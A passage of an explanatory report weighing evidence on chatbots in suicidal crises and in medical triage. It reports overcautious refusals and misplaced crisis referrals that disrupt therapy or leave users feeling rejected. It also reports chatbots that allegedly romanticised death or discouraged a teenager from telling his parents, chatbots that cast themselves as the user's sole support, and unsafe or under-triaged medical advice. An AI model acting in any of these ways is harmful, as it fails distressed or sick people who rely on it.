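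Zuromski and colleagues describe the same audit of 29 chatbots differently, reporting that most of them did provide emergency resources but often got the details wrong. Both descriptions can be accurate, since a chatbot that gives the wrong country's crisis number has provided a resource but still fails an adequacy test. But a legislator who reads only that none of the 29 passed could easily imagine that they all ignored a suicidal user.

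Zuromski and colleagues at Crisis Text Line report that chatbots now respond much better when a simulated teenager says outright that they want to die. The remaining failures mostly involve indirect hints, especially when a teenager spreads them over several messages, as real teenagers often do. In one study of indirect hints, chatbots replied inappropriately at least 20 per cent of the time. Companion chatbots do worse than general-purpose ones. The latest models get nearly perfect scores on the existing standard tests, but given these failures, the scores probably reflect the tests' limits as much as the models' ability.

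The most recent large audit, *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, November 2026), sent 41 models descriptions of 19 cases, including depression, bipolar disorder and recent bereavement, and collected 35,055 replies. Each case came in three versions, written as if by a clinician, a relative or the person concerned. The models mostly recommended treatments that they also rated highly when shown a list of options. Many gave clinicians detailed advice and everyone else simpler, more hedged answers. When asked about one type of treatment, such as medication, the models more often named options they had rated as poor first choices, though usually with conditions attached.

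Flathers and colleagues chose not to define correct answers, because experts disagree about many of these treatments. Their audit therefore describes the advice people get from current models but does not establish how much of it is harmful. It is also about treatment choice, so it provides little evidence about how the same models handle a suicidal crisis.

Clinicians also disagree about how a chatbot should reply in a crisis. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026) presents seven criteria, written with psychologists and psychiatrists, for replies to people with psychosis. Under these criteria, a chatbot should not validate a delusion, challenge it or offer practical advice. OpenAI, which also consulted clinicians, has published an example of a good reply to a user who believes that aircraft are stealing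 his thoughts. The reply tells him that no aircraft can do that and suggests a breathing exercise, so it appears to fail two of the criteria.

Audits can show that a chatbot is capable of giving a bad reply, and repeated audits can show whether new models are improving. They can't show how often real users receive bad replies, because the researchers choose the messages. They also can't show how a bad reply affects a user, who may recognise bad advice and ignore it, as Diel and colleagues point out.

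### What OpenAI's own figures show

OpenAI's estimates, unlike audits, come from real conversations. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15 per cent of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, 0.07 per cent show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 per cent may be unusually attached to ChatGPT. The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. OpenAI cautions that its detection methods produce false alarms and that the estimates may change considerably as the methods improve.

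OpenAI also reported that the October 2025 version of GPT-5 complied with its policy 91 per cent of the time on a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77 per cent for the previous version. The remaining 9 per cent is not an estimate of how often the model fails the million or more people who show signs of suicidal planning each week, because OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to produce failures. OpenAI wrote the policy and built the test itself, and the clinicians who rated replies for the company agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

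These figures show that a very large number of people in serious distress talk to ChatGPT, but not whether they felt better or worse afterwards. The rate could be 0.15 per cent if ChatGPT made people suicidal, if it calmed them, or if they simply told it what they already felt.

### How many deaths to expect anyway

Even if every allegation in the lawsuits is true, it remains unclear whether chatbots raise or lower the total number of suicides. Answering that requires knowing how many users would have died by suicide without chatbots.

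According to the World Health Organization's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use*, about 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021. IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025), a statement by the International Association for Suicide Prevention, gives the rate as 8.9 per 100,000 people a year, adjusted for age. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. If they die by suicide at roughly the world rate, the expected number of deaths is:

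1,200,000,000 × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 108,000 a year

Nearly 300 of OpenAI's users would die by suicide each day even if its chatbot had no effect on anyone. This estimate is rough, because the users are not a random sample of the world's population and many countries record suicides poorly. But the true number is very likely at least in the tens of thousands a year.

Many of those people will have told ChatGPT how they felt, if only because they use it for everything else. So a death after someone confided in a chatbot is not, by itself, evidence that the chatbot did harm, but the content of the conversation can be. If a chatbot discouraged a boy from telling his parents that he was suicidal, it is reasonable to think it made his death more likely. One such case is enough to prove that harm occurs, but such cases can't show the net effect, however many there are, because that also depends on how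 many deaths chatbots prevented. The table gives three invented possibilities.

| | Deaths the chatbot causes | Deaths it prevents | Total in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 0 | 0 | 108,000 |
| More harm than good | 1,500 | 500 | 109,000 |
| More good than harm | 500 | 1,500 | 107,000 |

Families could bring 33 well-founded lawsuits in either the second or third case. The cases would be hard to tell apart in national statistics, because each total is within 1 per cent of 108,000. The world suicide rate fell by about 1 per cent between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The WHO's latest estimates end in 2021, so they cover none of the time people have been using it.

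Counts of lives saved have the same weakness. If OpenAI's rate of 0.15 per cent still holds, about 1.8 million of its 1.2 billion users show signs of suicidal planning in a given week. At the world rate, about 2,100 users would die by suicide that week. Even if all 2,100 were among the 1.8 million, nearly 999 in every 1,000 of them would survive the week even with a chatbot that did nothing to help. A survivor who credits ChatGPT may be right, but would very probably have survived the week anyway.

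Elbarbary and colleagues include the survey of Replika users in their evidence on effectiveness, although they rate its risk of bias as a high concern. The 30 or so students who credited Replika with stopping their suicidal thoughts can't be counted as 30 lives saved, because most people who have such thoughts do not die by suicide.

### Why distress and chatbot use go together

Researchers could avoid relying on individual cases by comparing people who use chatbots with people who don't. But distressed people seek out chatbots, so users will be more distressed on average even if chatbots do them no harm. This is called confounding, in which something other than the suspected cause produces a difference between two groups.

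In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 200 are depressed. Half of the depressed people use a chatbot every day, compared with a tenth of the others. Of the 180 daily users, 100 (56 per cent) are depressed, compared with 100 (12 per cent) of the other 820 people. The chatbot has no effect on anyone in this example, yet its daily users are more than four times as likely to be depressed as other people. If it had cured 20 of the depressed users, 44 per cent of daily users would still be depressed, and a careless reader would conclude that the chatbot was harmful.

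The largest study of this kind found a much smaller difference. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 20,847 people in the spring of 2025. About 32 per cent of daily AI users had at least moderate symptoms of depression, compared with 26 per cent of everyone else. After the researchers adjusted for age, income, education and similar factors, the odds were about 30 per cent higher for daily users. The link held for personal use but not for work or school, which is equally consistent with chatbots harming people who confide in them and with unhappy people confiding in chatbots.

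Perlis and colleagues acknowledge that their data are consistent with AI use causing depression, depression causing AI use, or neither causing the other. They also could not rule out the influence of earlier psychiatric diagnoses. People who used AI several times a day scored no worse than those who used it once a day, which is weak evidence against the idea that more use simply does more harm.

Confounding can also hide harm. In the same survey, daily users were richer and better educated than other people, and such people tend to have less depression. A study that did not adjust for these differences could make a harmful product look safe.

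Following people over time helps separate cause from effect, because a cause has to come first. Diel and colleagues describe a study in which researchers surveyed 3,843 adolescents twice. Depression and anxiety at the first survey predicted dependence on chatbots at the second, but early dependence did not predict later depression or anxiety. This suggests that distress leads to dependence more than the reverse. It doesn't rule out harm from chatbots, since two surveys could easily miss a brief crisis, and an average over thousands of teenagers would not reveal severe damage to a few.

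In a randomised trial with 981 participants, also in the review, the randomly assigned conditions had no significant effect, but people who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse. The trial in which people gave up AI assistants and became slightly less lonely is better evidence that chatbots do some social harm.

Surveys that ask people directly about harm avoid some of these problems and raise others. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (2026) describes a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7 per cent said that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. This figure is hard to reconcile with another survey, cited by Diel and colleagues, in which few regular users reported harmful content. The adolescents may have used worse products, or some may have counted a scene in a role-playing story as encouragement. Researchers would need to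 read the conversations to find out, but Zuromski and colleagues found no evaluation that had examined real conversations between young people and chatbots.

### The case for acting before the rates are known

Supporters of restriction can accept this uncertainty and still argue for limits now. Waiting for better evidence may mean waiting indefinitely, because trials that expose people to a suspected harm are often unethical. Zuromski and colleagues found no study that had followed young users to see how chatbots affect their risk of suicide. They also point out that the companies that build these products devise the measures used to judge them. If lawmakers could act only once the rate of harm was known, a company would have less reason to measure it.

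ChatGPT's large number of users strengthens this argument. If it raised the suicide rate among its users by 0.1 per cent, about 108 more people would die each year, and none of the studies above could have detected it. People would not normally tolerate a toy or a kitchen appliance that killed 108 people a year just because the deaths were hard to find in national statistics. A defender of access can reply that an equally large reduction would be just as hard to detect, and that blocking the chatbot would then lead to about 108 more deaths a year. Better data would not settle the moral question of whether deaths a chatbot causes should count for more than deaths it fails to prevent.

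The evidence a limit needs also depends on how much help it removes. The Stanford policy brief calls for urgent action, but most of its recommendations would leave chatbots available. These recommendations include less flattery, effective transfer of users in crisis to other services, no claims to be a licensed therapist, and access for outside auditors. A few well-documented deaths are enough to justify limits like these, because users would lose little if the danger turned out to be rare. A ban on emotional support needs stronger evidence, since it would also remove whatever help chatbots give.

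The Habib complaint includes both kinds of demand. It faults ChatGPT for romanticising death, and a rule against romanticising death to a suicidal 15-year-old would deprive almost nobody of anything useful. It also faults ChatGPT for failing to end the conversation. A rule requiring chatbots to end such conversations would apply to every user who mentions suicide, including those with nobody else to talk to that night.

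## Refusals and referrals in a crisis

A chatbot that ends a conversation about suicide could hurt the user in three ways. It may withhold help it could have given. The user may feel rejected, which adds to the distress. The experience may also make the user less likely to seek help later, from software or from people. Each harm can occur without the others, though critics of refusals often treat them as one. For example, a user who feels rejected may still call a therapist the next day. The harms also need different remedies, because gentler wording could make a refusal hurt less but wouldn't supply the missing help.

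### How much help a refusal withholds

Outright refusal of people who disclose suicidal thoughts now seems fairly rare. Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, gave eight language models about 3,200 social-media posts from collections on suicide and self-harm. They counted a reply as a refusal if it declined to engage or offered a referral or disclaimer instead of a real answer. Phi-4-mini, a small model, refused 21 to 28 per cent of the posts, depending on the collection. Llama-3.1-8B refused up to 19 per cent and GPT-4o-mini up to 7 per cent, while most of the others almost never refused.

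A more widespread fault was inattention, where the model replied but overlooked what the person had disclosed. Such a reply may help the person about as little as a refusal would. Goel and colleagues also found that models refuse people who seek support partly because of their general tendency to refuse harmful requests. Weakening this tendency made the models acknowledge the risk of suicide less often, so reducing refusals does not necessarily make a model more helpful.

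A chatbot can also withhold help by giving a referral where it doesn't belong. In *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 250 scenarios from prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress in which patients deliberately revisit a traumatic memory. Nearly all the replies acknowledged the patient's feelings, but in the most severe scenarios three of the four models scored 0.22 to 0.33 out of 1 for therapeutic appropriateness. The models calmed patients during the exercise, offered false reassurance or inserted crisis numbers. On a second set of exercises, which help people question distorted thoughts, one model's task completion fell from 92 to 71 per cent when the researchers made the content more severe.

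Suhas and colleagues blame safety training. But no patients took part, and other AI models scored the replies. A model also can't detect whether a therapist is in the room. If someone is reliving a trauma alone at home, calming them down may be right, even though it breaks the treatment's rules. The study is therefore better evidence about chatbots that deliver structured therapy than about chatbots used in a crisis, where the value of the withheld help remains unknown.

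### Refusal felt as rejection

Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, introduced the term "abrupt refusal secondary harm" for the psychological harm a chatbot causes when its safety rules suddenly cut off an emotional conversation. The harm is secondary because it comes from the safeguard rather than the original distress. Their example is an anonymous post on RedNote, a Chinese social network. The writer had felt "100% unconditional empathy" from a chatbot until an automated safety warning interrupted and left them distressed and isolated.

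Ni and Yang explain the reaction through attachment theory, which describes how people bond with those they rely on for safety. They also compare it to a therapist dropping a client without warning, which counts as abandonment under the profession's ethics. They accept that a chatbot and its user have no agreed goals and that the chatbot has no professional duties, but argue that the user may still feel abandoned.

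Ni and Yang present a concept with one illustration. They call the proposed pathways heuristic, make no definitive causal claims and ask for trials that would separate harm caused by how a chatbot refuses from the effects of the user's existing vulnerability. They also want the trials to check whether a gentler, slower ending would prolong dangerous conversations. If the trials confirmed the harm, that would mainly be a reason to change how chatbots refuse, and would not show that they should answer every request.

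There is somewhat better evidence that people do feel this way. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental-health support and 21 mental-health professionals, all in the United States. They then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. Thirteen of the 32 users had experienced a refusal.

One interviewee felt shame the first time a chatbot refused to help. Another became angry and sad, as if he were losing a friend, and a third felt "kind of betrayed" while knowing that it was only a machine with safety protocols. When one man remarked that a single drink now made him tired, the chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice and told him to see a doctor. After that he no longer felt it was on his side. Softer refusals, which steer the conversation elsewhere, did not reliably hurt less. One woman preferred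 blunt refusals because she could at least recognise them.

The survey results are milder than the interviews. Participants rated the effect of refusals in written scenarios on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, with 4 as the midpoint. Users gave an average of 3.64 and professionals 4.07. Across both groups, the average was 3.49 for the first few hours and 4.07 for the longer term, so participants thought a typical refusal hurts a little at first but does no lasting damage. The scenarios came from news stories and Reddit, where complaints predominate, and a fairer selection might have produced higher ratings. But many participants were judging somebody else's experience, and the ratings varied widely, so refusals could have badly hurt a few people even though the averages were close to neutral.

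The professionals mostly supported referral in a crisis. One cited the duty to do no harm and argued that it is safest to defer to a person because nobody can know how a user will interpret the chatbot's output. They also saw risks in referral. One said that simply giving a crisis number could feel as if the AI were "hanging up on them". Another expected a hopeless person to conclude that even the AI didn't want to help.

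The argument from unpredictability is weaker than it looks because users' reactions to a referral are also unpredictable, as the professional who made the argument conceded. A better reason for referral is that a trained person can assess the danger and send help. One professional said clients often feel betrayed when she has to escalate their suicidal intent, but she can usually try to rebuild their trust afterwards. She doubted a chatbot could do the same.

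### Whether a refusal puts people off seeking help

No study appears to have tracked whether people seek less help after a refusal. The nearest evidence is a few mixed accounts from Tang and colleagues' interviews. One man, who lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre, came to think that ChatGPT had been right to send him for help and wished he had listened sooner. Another user switched from ChatGPT to Gemini. A third accepted that the response was only meant to be safe but was left feeling that nobody could help.

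The trial in which people gave up AI assistants suggests that losing a chatbot can lead some people to turn back to their friends, but its participants weren't in crisis. Ni and Yang's prediction that abrupt refusals will discourage people from seeking human support is plausible but untested.

It would be hard to tell from observation alone how a chatbot's refusal affects whether people seek help. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) cites research on "help negation", the tendency of people with more severe symptoms to be the least willing to seek help. If a chatbot refuses such a person and they then contact nobody, they might have contacted nobody anyway. A company could get a clearer answer by randomly varying the wording of its referrals and asking consenting users a week later what they had done.

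### Whether people act on a referral

Many people don't follow a referral. None of Ajmani and colleagues' respondents called a helpline, even when the chatbot repeatedly recommended one. One respondent, frustrated that the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", went to sleep. Few of these respondents were actively suicidal, but Nepal and colleagues cite evidence that most people who see a crisis line's details while searching online about suicide don't call it. Many patients also miss follow-up appointments after emergency care for a suicidal crisis.

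Referrals from human counsellors also fail fairly often. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* (Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes an American study of 376 callers to a crisis line. Of the callers whom counsellors referred to mental-health care, 44 per cent went on to use it. The main barriers for the rest were cost, practical obstacles and their attitudes to treatment.

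Some people avoid crisis lines because they fear what might happen if they call. Counsellors on 988, the American national line, must start an emergency response if they judge that someone is at imminent risk and less invasive options have failed. They may send the police or an ambulance, sometimes without the person's consent. *Public Awareness and Perceptions of the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline* (Aubel, Lund and colleagues, 2026) describes such interventions as infrequent, and cites a national survey in which about two in five adults worried that contacting 988 might lead to a police response, a forced hospital stay, charges they couldn't pay or other people finding out. One of the users Tang and colleagues interviewed had these worries, and said that 988 had checked her location before.

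Despite these fears, when Aubel and colleagues surveyed 3,531 Californian adults in late 2024, about 72 per cent said they would be at least somewhat likely to contact 988 if they or someone they knew were in crisis. People with household incomes below $50,000 were the most likely to rule it out, with about a fifth saying they were very unlikely to contact it. Saying this in a survey is much easier than making the call. Only about a quarter of respondents had heard of 988 before the researchers described it, so a chatbot that gives the number is telling many users something they don't know.

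In the example of Maya's panic attack, refusing to talk and giving a crisis line's number would lower average distress only if more than half of the people in her position called. A chatbot that gave the number and kept talking would do better, unless continuing the conversation stopped people from calling, which nobody seems to have measured. The calculation assumes that the conversation helps. If it would leave Maya worse off than doing nothing, ending it would be better even if nobody called.

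### Whether crisis lines work

Spahn and colleagues reviewed 24 studies of easily accessible help for suicidal adults, most of them about telephone or text services. People were consistently less distressed and less suicidal after contacting a crisis line. But most studies compared the same people before and after contact, with no control group. In one American study, 79 per cent of people who had received follow-up calls from a crisis line said the calls had stopped them from killing themselves. This figure has the same weakness as the reports from Replika users.

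Death records provide stronger evidence. The United States replaced its ten-digit crisis number with 988 in July 2022 and spent about $1.5 billion on the service. HealthDay's *988 Hotline Leads to Fewer Suicides Among Young People, Study Finds* (2026) reports that between the change and the end of 2024, suicides among people aged 15 to 34 were about 11 per cent lower than past trends predicted, a difference of 4,372 deaths. The medical journal JAMA published the research in April 2026.

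*988 hotline linked to thousands fewer youth suicide deaths since launch* (Shastri, 2026) describes several comparisons the researchers made because the suicide rate had fallen nationwide. The gap between expected and actual deaths was significantly larger in the ten states where calls had risen most. It was smaller among people over 65, who are less likely to use the line. England, which had no comparable service, showed no similar change. These results make coincidence less likely, though states that promoted 988 heavily may have improved other services at the same time.

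Supporters of referral therefore have some evidence about deaths, which supporters of chatbots lack. But that evidence is about a well-funded line with a memorable number, not about the effect of a chatbot giving that number to someone who doesn't want to call. The services available for referral can also change. In 2025 the federal government cut 988's specialised service for LGBTQ+ young people, and in April 2026 the health secretary said officials were working to restore it. During such a gap, a chatbot can still refer a gay teenager to 988's general line, but not to the specialised service.

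### What chatbots do when the user says no

Since many people decline a referral, the chatbot's next reply also matters. In September 2026, Nepal and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies. The simulated user began by expressing a passive wish to be dead, active thoughts of suicide or an intention to act. Each time the chatbot recommended outside help, the user declined, up to ten times, with lines such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you". The user then changed the subject to medieval history, which tested whether the chatbot would bring up outside help again.

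Every conversation included a referral, nearly always in the first reply and to a named service. After that, the chatbots differed in how long they kept recommending outside help when users refused it. Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 refusals, and Claude Opus 5.5 through 0.01. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. The table shows six of them. Its first three columns of figures give the share of replies while the user was declining help, and the last gives the share of conversations.

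| Chatbot | Urged outside help | Asked about safety | Offered to keep talking | Raised outside help again after the change of subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.9% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 99.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 96.7% | 11.0% | 26.3% | 82.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.6% | 97.0% | 97.7% | 82.7% |
| ChatGPT default model | 43.1% | 98.4% | 100.0% | 34.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 19.2% | 83.5% | 97.3% | 1.3% |
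| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 76.0% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash repeated the referral and hardly ever asked whether the user was safe. Claude Opus 5.5 asked about safety in every reply but seldom mentioned anyone else who could help. Nepal and colleagues say it is unclear how persistent a chatbot should be, though they find it hard to justify dropping the subject after one refusal. Chatbots that gave up sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. This conflicts with the aim of suicide-prevention training for laypeople, which is to connect the person with care.

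The chatbots almost never asked why the user didn't want help, whether or not they persisted. Of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek help, only 2 per cent included a question about barriers. A user who was afraid of the police would usually have had to mention that fear without being asked.

Chatbots sustained only 1.26 more refusals when the user intended to act than when the user passively wished to be dead. The gap was clearer after the change of subject, when they returned to outside help in 68 per cent of the conversations about intent and 40 per cent of those about a passive wish. In all five product lines where the researchers tested two versions, the newer one persisted less. The researchers couldn't tell why. Developers may have been responding to complaints about repetitive referrals, or the change may be an unintended effect of other training.

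Most of the 17 chatbots offered to keep talking in the great majority of replies, so the abrupt ending that Ni and Yang describe does not seem typical of these models. But Nepal and colleagues accessed them through a developer interface, without the classifiers and scripts that companies may add to their consumer apps, which could still cut a conversation off. The scripted user also never explained or softened a refusal, though a real person might.

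### Three messages

How much help a refusal withholds depends on the message. If a man who has said he wants to die asks how much of his medicine would kill him, declining to tell him withholds information but no help. He may still feel rejected or search elsewhere, but neither is a good reason to answer. The chatbot does withhold help if it also refuses to talk about why he wants to die. Goel and colleagues make the same distinction, arguing that firm limits on instructions for self-harm need not extend to the distress around them. People can want methods and support at once. In a study of a Dutch suicide-prevention forum that Spahn and colleagues reviewed, 12 per cent of the users surveyed had visited it to look for methods.

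Suppose a woman writes that she has been thinking about killing herself, without asking for anything. There is no dangerous information to withhold, so refusing to engage protects her only if the chatbot's reply would have harmed her or if the refusal leads her to better help. Referring her to a crisis line is worthwhile because a counsellor can send someone to her and a chatbot usually can't. If she says she will kill herself tonight, the chatbot should keep urging her to contact someone, even if that annoys her. But if she has had such thoughts for years and called the line yesterday, repeating the number a fifth time adds little and may well make her feel dismissed.

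Someone may instead ask for company, writing at one in the morning that the nights are unbearable and asking the chatbot to stay until it gets light. A refusal would probably feel more like rejection by a friend than a refusal of either other message would. The chatbot should find out whether they are in danger, but if they aren't, refusing doesn't prevent an emergency. About 16 per cent of Ajmani and colleagues' respondents went to sleep after talking to the AI, which the researchers took as a sign that the crisis had eased. One night like that probably does little harm. If the same person asks every night for three months, the chatbot may have taken the place of other people, and referring them to a crisis line would do little about that.

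## Medical advice: wrong answers against withheld answers

A chatbot's reply about chest pain is easier to judge than its reply to someone who wants company through the night. Doctors can agree beforehand, at least roughly, on what a person with given symptoms should do, and researchers can then score hundreds of replies against that standard. Triage means deciding how soon someone needs care and from whom. A chatbot can under-triage, which keeps a sick person at home, or over-triage, which sends a well person to hospital. A test that counts both errors measures the target risk and a countervailing risk on the same cases, which the studies of suicidal users could not do.

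Refusing to answer has much the same effect as over-triage. A chatbot that tells everyone to see a doctor never under-triages anyone, but it doesn't help people decide whether to go. Someone who can't afford the visit may stay home anyway, knowing no more than before.

### How caution exchanges one error for the other

In an example with invented numbers, 1,000 people ask a chatbot about chest pain, and 20 of them are having a heart attack. The chatbot estimates each person's chance of a heart attack and sends everyone above a threshold to hospital.

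| Threshold | Heart attacks kept at home | Others sent to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 of 20 | 60 of 980 |
| 2% | 1 of 20 | 160 of 980 |

The lower threshold gets four more people with heart attacks to hospital, along with 100 people who are not having one. Most people would accept 25 needless trips for each additional heart attack caught. They might not accept the same ratio for sore throats, where a missed case is rarely fatal. The chatbot would have to get better at telling who needs hospital care to reduce both missed cases and needless trips.

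Real models show the same pattern. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 models on 269 patient messages, first alone and then with a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented. With GPT-5.5, the instruction reduced cases of missed care from 34 to 8 among the 146 messages that required a professional. It also increased cases of unnecessary care from 53 to 70 among the 123 messages that required only self-care or a further question.

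The instruction looks worthwhile on these messages, but more than half of them described someone who needed care. If only 50 in 1,000 real users needed care, the same error rates would mean about 9 fewer missed cases and 131 more needless referrals for every 1,000 users. How cautious a chatbot should be therefore depends on how many of its users need care, and a test made up mostly of sick patients will favour caution.

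### Faults in the answers

In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) asked each of four chatbots the same 222 questions in late 2024 and collected 888 answers. The questions resembled those people type into search engines, such as how to treat a baby with a high fever. Physicians (the paper gives their number as both 15 and 16) rated the answers without knowing which chatbot wrote them. They marked an answer as problematic if it fell below the standard of a specialist's written reply, and as unsafe if acting on it could harm a patient.

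| Model | Problematic | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.6% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.5% | Between Claude's and Llama's |
| GPT-4o | 31.5% | 13.5% |
| Llama 3 | 43.2% | 13.1% |

Several answers recommended giving babies water, which can kill a young infant. The most common fault was failing to ask for necessary details. When asked what to do about a child who had swallowed a penny, GPT-4o didn't check whether the object could be a button battery, which doctors must remove urgently.

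Only one physician rated each answer, and no doctors answered the same questions for comparison. Draelos and colleagues think doctors give unsafe answers far less than 5 per cent of the time, but they did not measure this. Their list of faults also had no category for needless caution, so the study could not weigh unsafe answers against overcautious ones.

Newer models have replaced all four. CARE-Bench tested models closer to what people use now, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, though the companies have since released newer ones. Given only the patient's words, these models chose the right action for 33 to 52 per cent of messages. They still often failed to ask questions, requesting more information only a third of the time when that was the right step, even with the added instruction.

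Hua and colleagues scored something different from Draelos and colleagues, so comparing their figures can't show how much the models have improved. CARE-Bench also relies heavily on GPT-5.5, which helped write the cases and classified every reply. A doctoral student in public health and a medical trainee reviewed the cases.

### What happened when the public used chatbots

A model that gives good answers to well-described cases may still be little help to an ordinary person. *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes an Oxford trial with 1,298 British adults. Participants read scenarios written by doctors, then tried to identify the condition and decide what to do. The researchers randomly assigned them to use a chatbot or their usual source, such as a search engine. According to 404 Media's *Chatbots Make Terrible Doctors,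 New Study Finds* (2026), the models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+.

In the trial, the models were about 95 per cent accurate when they received the scenarios directly, but only about 35 per cent accurate when members of the public used them, according to figures cited in *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026). People with a chatbot made no better decisions than people without one.

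The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reports that about half the mistakes seemed to come from users leaving out important information. Small differences in wording also changed the advice. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes two participants who told GPT-4o about a headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o correctly advised immediate care for the one who called it the worst headache ever, but suggested that the one who called it a terrible headache rest in a dark room, which could have been fatal.

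The trial found that the chatbots were no better than the alternatives, but it did not find that they did harm. Blocking them would have made no difference to the average participant who searched the web instead. Participants were also acting out someone else's illness. A person in real pain can describe it better and has more reason to keep asking.

Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, is stricter. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, he advises patients not to use public chatbots for diagnosis or triage at all. That is reasonable advice for someone who can phone a nurse, but the Oxford trial gives no reason to expect that someone who goes back to a search engine will make better decisions than with a chatbot.

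According to The Star, OpenAI replied that it had phased out the model used in the trial and that its own data showed newer models making far fewer errors. One of the Oxford researchers responds in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that triage studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain. Repeating the trial with current models would be better evidence than either claim, because the failures arose mainly in the conversation between person and model.

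### How many emergencies ChatGPT Health misses

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. A month later Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues published a safety evaluation of it, the first independent one according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*. They wrote 60 cases, varied each in 16 ways and collected 960 replies. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that the product rated 65 per cent of non-urgent cases as too urgent and 52 per cent of emergencies as not urgent enough. epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) reports that it recognised classic emergencies such as stroke, but that its advice became much less urgent when the symptoms were played down.

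The figure for emergencies is less reliable than it seems. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that it rests on four cases, two of asthma attacks and two of a dangerous complication of diabetes. Of the 33 missed emergencies, 28 involved asthma. The chatbot also had to choose one of four letters in the test and was not allowed to ask questions.

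Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the same four cases to six other models. In the original format, the models under-triaged 17 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 50 per cent when the researchers rewrote the cases as messages a patient might send and let the models answer freely. It fell to 21 per cent when the models had to answer the same messages with a single letter. In every free-text "miss", the model still told the patient to get care the same day. In most of the free-text answers to these cases, the model made the next step depend on something the patient could check, such as a blood-sugar reading.

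So the scoring is less objective than it appears. A physician who reviewed some of the replies did not agree that the asthma patients had to go to an emergency department at once. But Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, and one physician's opinion can't determine the right standard. Their results do confirm that errors occur in both directions, since the free-text answers across all 60 cases were over-cautious slightly more often than under-cautious.

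Users can't rely on a chatbot's stated confidence to spot a bad answer. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), confidence was high in all 23 replies that underrated an emergency.

### Chatbots that ask before they answer

OpenAI objected to the Mount Sinai study on similar grounds, saying that people are meant to give ChatGPT Health more context through follow-up questions (Advisory Board, 2026). Letting the chatbot ask questions should reduce both kinds of error, because more information makes it easier to tell sick people from well ones.

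Breda and colleagues tested this at Google with 13,917 Fitbit app users who had symptoms of their own. They randomly assigned each person to one of five chatbots. One let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do, and the other four drew out more information. Those four were on average about 28 per cent more accurate at including the right diagnosis among their five suggestions. All five chatbots used the same model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was already old, so the gain came from the way the chatbots ran the conversation.

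The researchers also compared the chatbots with clinicians who read the same conversations, and the chatbots' lists of diagnoses were more accurate. The comparison put the clinicians at a disadvantage because they could neither examine the patients nor ask them anything. The study counted a diagnosis as correct if it matched what patients said a doctor had told them. It did not measure whether anyone got better or went to hospital in time. Still, it suggests that a company can make its chatbot safer without making it answer less.

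### Tools for clinicians

The best evidence that AI advice improves care comes from tools that only clinicians see. Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, staffed mostly by clinical officers, who have less training than doctors. Its AI tool reads the clinician's notes during a visit and shows a red warning if it detects a serious problem. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits with and without the tool. Independent physicians who read the notes found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors when clinicians had the tool. The researchers came from Penda and OpenAI, whose model the tool uses.

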